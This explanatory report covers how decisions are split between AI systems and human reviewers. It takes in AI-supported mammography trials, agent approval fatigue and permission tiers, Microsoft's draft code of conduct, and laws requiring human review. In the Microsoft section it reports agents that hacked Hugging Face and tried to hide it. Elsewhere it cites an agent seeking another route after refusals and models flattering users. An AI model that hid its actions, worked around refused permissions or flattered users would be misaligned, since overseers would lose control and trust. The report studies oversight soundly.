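In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI, the large Swedish trial mentioned earlier, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious findings. Mammograms with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

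Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. An interval cancer is one that screening missed and a doctor diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the previous round.

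| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

The trial's main purpose was to rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers, which it narrowly did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced missed cancers.

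Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, and treating those does harm. The AI-supported group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), though Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

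If workload means the number of readings, the 44.2% drop implies that only about one mammogram in nine went to a second radiologist. The AI made a consequential decision, because a woman with a low score lost her second reader. But one radiologist still read her mammogram, even if the score was wrong.

MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, screening with AI as the only initial reader would have found 0.98 times as many cancers as screening with two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). However, a conference of radiologists made the final decision on mammograms that the AI flagged. This is evidence that AI can replace the initial readers, at least for finding cancers, but not that it can decide whom to call back.

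*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut the reading workload by 33.5% in Denmark. It emphasises that the benefits depend on the software and on how a service uses it, so other screening services may get different results.

### When an agent asks permission too often

A radiologist makes one decision about each woman, but an AI agent that works on a computer may take hundreds of actions in a day, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. A common safeguard is to make the agent ask a person before each risky action. After enough requests, people start to approve them without reading them, which is called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, have named approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

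More requests can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can have a worse outcome than one that sends five. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, two of them harmful. A tired reviewer who sees all 500 might stop 20% of the harmful ones, or four in ten days. Now suppose a filter sends only the 20 riskiest actions each day, and these include 80% of the harmful ones. A fresher reviewer who stops 90% of the harmful actions they see would stop about 14 in ten days. At those catch rates, the filter would stop more harmful actions than full review even if it picked out only a quarter of them.

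*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the request what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

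Refusing a request may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes a user who refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it try another route and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A limit should therefore cover the effect the user wants to prevent, such as deleting a file, because many commands may produce the same effect.

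Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that constantly approving an agent's requests does lasting damage to the person who does it. That person has to follow the agent's plan, judge each request as an expert would and do their own work at the same time, while the agent takes over the tasks that kept their skills in practice. The authors sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", and trace it to an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

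They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to evaluate and train agents. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that write that way, which makes careful review harder still.

The position paper has no experiment of its own. The evidence on lost skills is early, and some of it comes from developers' accounts of their own experience. The fall in Polish physicians' unaided detection of adenomas fits the argument but doesn't confirm it. The feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the paper doesn't show that it is happening.

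Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent acts and needs someone to authorise it. They partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that people rarely study every detail and that explanations can mislead them. This is reasonable, because explanations did little to protect radiologists from wrong diagnoses. It also supports asking people for approval less often, though Mitchell and colleagues don't propose removing them.

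### Limits instead of constant approval

A simple alternative is to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies fixed rules in order. The gate blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a safe list and sends everything else to a person.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which agents help scientists run large computations. The agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It has to ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change there could alter its own permissions. It also needs approval each time it submits a computation. The table extends this approach to an office agent.

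| Action | What an error would cost | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project log | Nothing changes | Allow |
| Edit a file in the project folder | Someone restores the old version | Allow, and show all the edits together at the end |
| Change settings elsewhere on the computer | Other programs may break | Ask |
| Send a payment | The money may be gone | Show the amount and recipient, and ask every time |
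| Turn off its own activity log | Nobody can trace what it does next | Block |

Software can move actions up this table by making them reversible. An agent can put files in a recycling folder instead of deleting them, save messages as drafts and work on a copy of a database. The person then decides only once, when the agent is ready to send the messages or replace the real database. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends that each request show whether the user could undo the action.

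Another method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that stops its actions from affecting anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut approval requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. The protection depends on the sandbox's settings, and an error in them could expose far more than one bad approval would.

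When a person does have to decide, they may need to do more than approve or reject the agent's proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person so that they can correct a proposed action or add missing information.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft forbids these models from ever resisting correction or shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called for urgency after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to hide what they had done.

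The draft relies mainly on limits around a task, not on approval of every step. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the main ones:

- Autonomous work has an agreed stopping point, and the model may not continue past it or restart without new authorisation.
- The model should have no more access to a system than it needs.
- It must show people "durable operations", presumably those with lasting effects, before it runs them.
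- Text that it finds in files, on web pages or in messages from other AI systems has no authority over it by default.
- It must fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code.

According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, an agent that delegates work to other agents must hold them to limits at least as strict as its own, and those agents must also obey shutdown instructions.

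A stopping point seems a better use of human attention than a long series of requests, because the person makes one considered decision about whether to continue. But the draft describes how models should behave, and Microsoft was not yet using it in training when the draft was published. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027. Even a well-trained model may break a rule, so software outside the model has to enforce the stopping point and the access limits. The draft also makes organisations that deploy these models responsible for using them appropriately. Hennis advises those organisations to treat the code as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, not as a control.

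### An allocation table

Whether an AI system or a person should make a decision depends mostly on four questions. How serious would an error be, and could anyone undo it? Is there a hard check? Has anyone tested the system on this class of case? Would a reviewer add information, either from facts outside the file or from their own skilled reading?

| Situation | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Errors are minor or easy to undo | The AI, with audits of a sample |
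| Errors are serious, but a hard check covers everything people will rely on | The AI, if the output passes; a person approves the specification |
| Errors are serious, no hard check is complete, the class is tested and the reviewer adds information | A person, with the AI sorting cases or advising |
| The same, but the reviewer adds nothing | The AI, if tests show that severe errors are rare enough, with audits and appeals |
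| Errors are serious, no hard check is complete and the class is untested | A specialist, after further tests; the AI may propose |

This table is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole. If the law requires a human decision, or the affected person is owed one, a person should decide regardless of the table. Here is how the table would apply to four decisions.

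| Question | Routine change to a booking website | Refusal of housing benefit | Screening mammogram | Footbridge with a new kind of joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or irreversible? | No, the old version can come back in minutes | Yes, an eviction may be permanent | Yes, a missed cancer can grow | Yes, once people walk on it |
| Hard check? | Partly, a test suite | Only for the arithmetic and fixed limits | No | Only for known loads and known ways to fail |
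| Tested class? | Yes | Ordinary households, yes; unusual ones, often no | Yes, if the local service has tested the software | No |
| Does the reviewer add information? | Sometimes | Yes, by hearing the claimant | Yes, by reading the image | Some, but physical tests add more |
| Who decides? | The AI | A caseworker | A radiologist, after the AI sorts the scans | Engineers, after testing a prototype |

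The AI system can make the code change itself only because the change is routine. A change to the same website that deletes old bookings or exposes patients' names would be hard to reverse, so a person should decide whether to make it.

A housing benefit office can treat approvals and refusals differently. Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 claims and recommends refusing 200, 20 of them wrongly. The office could let the system approve the other 800 and audit a sample, since a wrong approval mainly costs money. Caseworkers would then have time to speak to all 200 claimants facing refusal, which they should do before seeing the AI's reasons. If they only reread the files, they would add little information and the claimants would not really have had a hearing.

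Reading mammograms is the decision most likely to move from radiologists to the AI. A trial in which no radiologist read the lowest-risk scans could show whether interval cancers rose. If they didn't, and radiologists' readings of those scans added nothing, the lowest-risk scans would go to the AI according to the table. Radiologists could keep reading the higher-risk scans.

A human decision may not be enough for the footbridge, because the engineers have no track record with the new joint either. Their approval of the AI's design is weak evidence that it will hold. They could load a prototype until it breaks and compare the result with a prediction they wrote down beforehand. They could then open the bridge to a few people at a time, with sensors on the joint. If many such bridges stand for years, the joint will become part of a tested class.

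Decisions can also move back from the AI system to people. If the screening service buys new scanners or the supplier updates its software, the old results may no longer apply. The service should then go back to having two radiologists read each mammogram until it has tested the new combination of scanners and software.

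## What does the law require of human review?

Some laws require a person to take part in a decision, so an organisation can't always choose how much of it to hand to an AI system. These laws differ in when the person must act and in what authority and knowledge the person needs. As of December 2026, some of the most detailed ones are not yet in force.

### Solely automated decisions in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. It prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to give their side, contest the result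 and have a human intervene.

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision is made. If nobody is, and an exception covers the decision, the affected person can ask for human review afterwards. This gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer beforehand. For example, a bank whose staff really decide on loans doesn't owe applicants the Article 22 right to contest the decision.

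A lot then depends on what counts as involvement. The European regulators' 2017 guidelines, quoted in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), exclude "a token review". The Dutch regulator went further in a 2025 draft, arguing that reviewers need genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when warranted (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

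The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has also considered what happens when one company produces a score and another acts on it. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a woman in Germany who failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions.

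The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Without this reading, the woman couldn't have got an explanation from anyone, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. The ruling set no percentage threshold for "strongly". But a company that sells AI recommendations can't assume that its customers' staff make the decisions just because they sign the letters.

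Regulators enforce Article 22, but slowly. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had blocked accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the Dutch authority found no human intervention. Uber plans to appeal and maintains that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Because the authority found no reviewer, its decision does little to settle how much review would have been enough.

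Article 22 may change as part of a wider reform of the GDPR. EU governments agreed their position on the reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that negotiations on the final text were still to come.

### The AI Act and its delay

The EU's AI Act is more specific about reviewers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them safely, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,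 training, authority and support.

Neither article applies yet to these systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. It also softened a general duty on organisations, which now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

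Awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, and compliance with it is hard to check. An employer might try to meet it with a training course, but the 20-hour course in Pakistan did not stop physicians from following bad advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but would have to see how reviewers handle known errors to find out whether they would press it.

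Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks help keep one checker from copying the other, but the second check adds nothing when the same lookalike fools both. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

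### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. If a prescription renewal counts as a significant decision, a British version of Utah's Doctronic system would need either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal basis.

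Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but ministers can do so through regulations. It requires less human involvement from the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. If an officer could object but never does, the decisions would not count as entirely automated.

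The ICO (2026), the data protection regulator, has consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft says a reviewer needs real authority, an understanding of the basis for the output and the ability to override it. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming. EPIC, a US privacy group, objects that the guidance covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, which leaves out every system with an adequate reviewer.

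In 2019 the UK Information Commissioner's Office advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. Following this advice can make decisions less accurate when the system is accurate, because a less accurate reviewer with no extra information often does best by agreeing every time. To tell whether such a reviewer was careless, a regulator would need to see what the reviewer did when the system was wrong.

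### Agencies and insurers in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on rights or safety. This resembles the SCHUFA test because it depends on how much the output influences the decision, not on who formally makes it.

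The memorandum gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must test a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, train and assess the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these practices.

California has a narrower and firmer rule for health insurance. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The law doesn't require the same review for approvals, so an insurer can automate those and pay reviewers only for requests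 it may refuse.

California's privacy regulator has also written rules for automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. Their main duties begin on 1 January 2027, as Rijo notes. The rules do not apply if a person is involved in the decision, which they define as knowing how to interpret the output, analysing it along with other relevant information, and having authority to change the decision. This definition is more precise than "meaningful", but a business could meet all three conditions with a reviewer who misses most errors.

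### A lawyer's duty to check

Some duties to review AI output come from rules that predate AI. A lawyer who files a document in court is responsible for its contents, no matter who or what drafted it. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner sued a former head of Alabama's prison system in federal court. In 2025, defence lawyers filed two motions citing cases that didn't exist. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT to add supporting citations while reviewing a colleague's draft. Neither that lawyer nor the others whose names were on the motions looked up the citations, and the prisoner's lawyers discovered the problem.

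In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also required them to give her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judge in every other case they were working on. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment evidently weren't deterring other lawyers.

Nobody checked whether the cases existed, though anyone with a legal database can do this in a minute or two. Having several lawyers on the motions didn't help, because each relied on someone else to check. The reviewer was also the person who introduced the errors.

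### Does anyone have to measure whether review works?

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When a person reviews | What the reviewer needs | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Before, or afterwards on request | Real influence, according to regulators | No set measure |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk rules start in December 2027 | During use; before anyone acts on a biometric match | Competence, training, authority and support | How the system operates |
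| UK data law | In force, with guidance unfinished | Before, or afterwards on request | "Meaningful" involvement, undefined in the Act | No set measure |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply | Depends on the use; appeals come afterwards | Training and assessment | The system's performance and risks |
| California insurance law | In force | Before a denial | A licence and relevant clinical competence | The tool's performance and outcomes |
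| California privacy rules | Main duties start in January 2027 | Before, or on appeal | Ability to interpret the output and change the decision | No catch rate |
| US lawyers' duty to the court | In force | Before filing | A licence to practise | Nothing, though opponents and judges find some errors |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch or a maximum share of correct outputs that a reviewer may wrongly override. The reviewer who corrects 40% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs could satisfy most of these rules and still leave more mistakes than the AI system made alone.

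Regulators might still be able to ask an organisation that relies on human review, such as a bank, to measure whether the review has any effect. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply, and the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA ruling that a law authorising automated decisions must include measures to minimise the risk of errors. So far, reviewers' formal authority has received more attention than the results of their reviews, and even that authority may be hard to use. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the people with the power to override a system are the ones who get penalised.

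### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that they depend on oversight that the evidence suggests people mostly can't provide. Such a rule then makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and shifts blame from the agency that chose the algorithm and the company that built it to the employee who approved its output.

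Some evidence supports the worry about false reassurance. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a human was involved, and warns that this can happen even if the human doesn't improve anything. These studies measure attitudes, so they don't show that agencies buy worse systems because a reviewer is there to reassure the public.

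Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on whether they had a real chance of catching the error. The lawyers in Alabama did, since looking up a case is easy. A caseworker who has three minutes to approve a benefit refusal, and can't see how the system reached it, has no real chance. Punishing that caseworker would not change the time limit or the system.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit that justification to democratic review. This would fill the gap in the last column of the table. It would also be expensive, especially for a small council with few cases to test, and a trial before adoption can't cover kinds of cases that haven't come up yet.

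### Someone to challenge

One reply to Green is that a reviewer does more than catch errors. A named reviewer also gives the people affected someone to question and, if necessary, take to court. The woman in the SCHUFA case had no such person. The credit agency pointed to the lender, and the lender couldn't explain the score. If an AI system stops a family's housing benefit, the family can call a named caseworker and explain that the landlord entered the wrong rent, an error that rereading the file wouldn't reveal.

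This is a good argument for human review on appeal, but a weaker one for requiring someone to approve every output beforehand, because most of the people affected never meet that reviewer. The argument also fails if the reviewer can't change the result. In-Mind gives the example of a doctor who has no authority to alter an AI system's decisions, but whose presence gives patients the false impression that they can contest them.

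The reply also leaves much of Green's argument unanswered. A caseworker can correct one family's rent figure, but if the system misreads every lease of a certain kind, only the agency or the developer can fix the error. Affected people therefore need a way to challenge the organisation as well as the caseworker. The SCHUFA ruling moves in this direction by placing duties on the company that produces the score.

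### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that regulators focus too much on one person and one machine. On this relational account, the quality of oversight depends on how professionals deal with one another, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. Reviewers keep developing their expertise as they compare cases with colleagues, disagree and learn what happened afterwards.

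AI can weaken those relationships. A physician who gets a confident answer from a model may not ask a colleague who might have objected. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Someone who gets used to this affirmation may also become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues.

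Reviewers need a working relationship with developers, who can fix failures that reviewers see. In the invented outbreak described earlier, a nurse might notice patients coming back short of oxygen, a physician might recognise a new disease, and only the developer might be able to change the triage system. If they didn't tell each other, the system could keep sending infected patients home even if each of them did their own job well. Article 26 of the AI Act requires a small part of this communication. An organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a serious risk must tell the developer and the authorities, and stop using the system.

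Banks proposes a theory but doesn't test it in a trial, so how much these relationships improve catch rates is unknown. Colleagues can also talk one another into the same mistake, which is why the AI Act requires separate confirmation of a biometric match. A hospital could have staff make their first judgments independently, then discuss disagreements using the patient's account and the eventual outcome.
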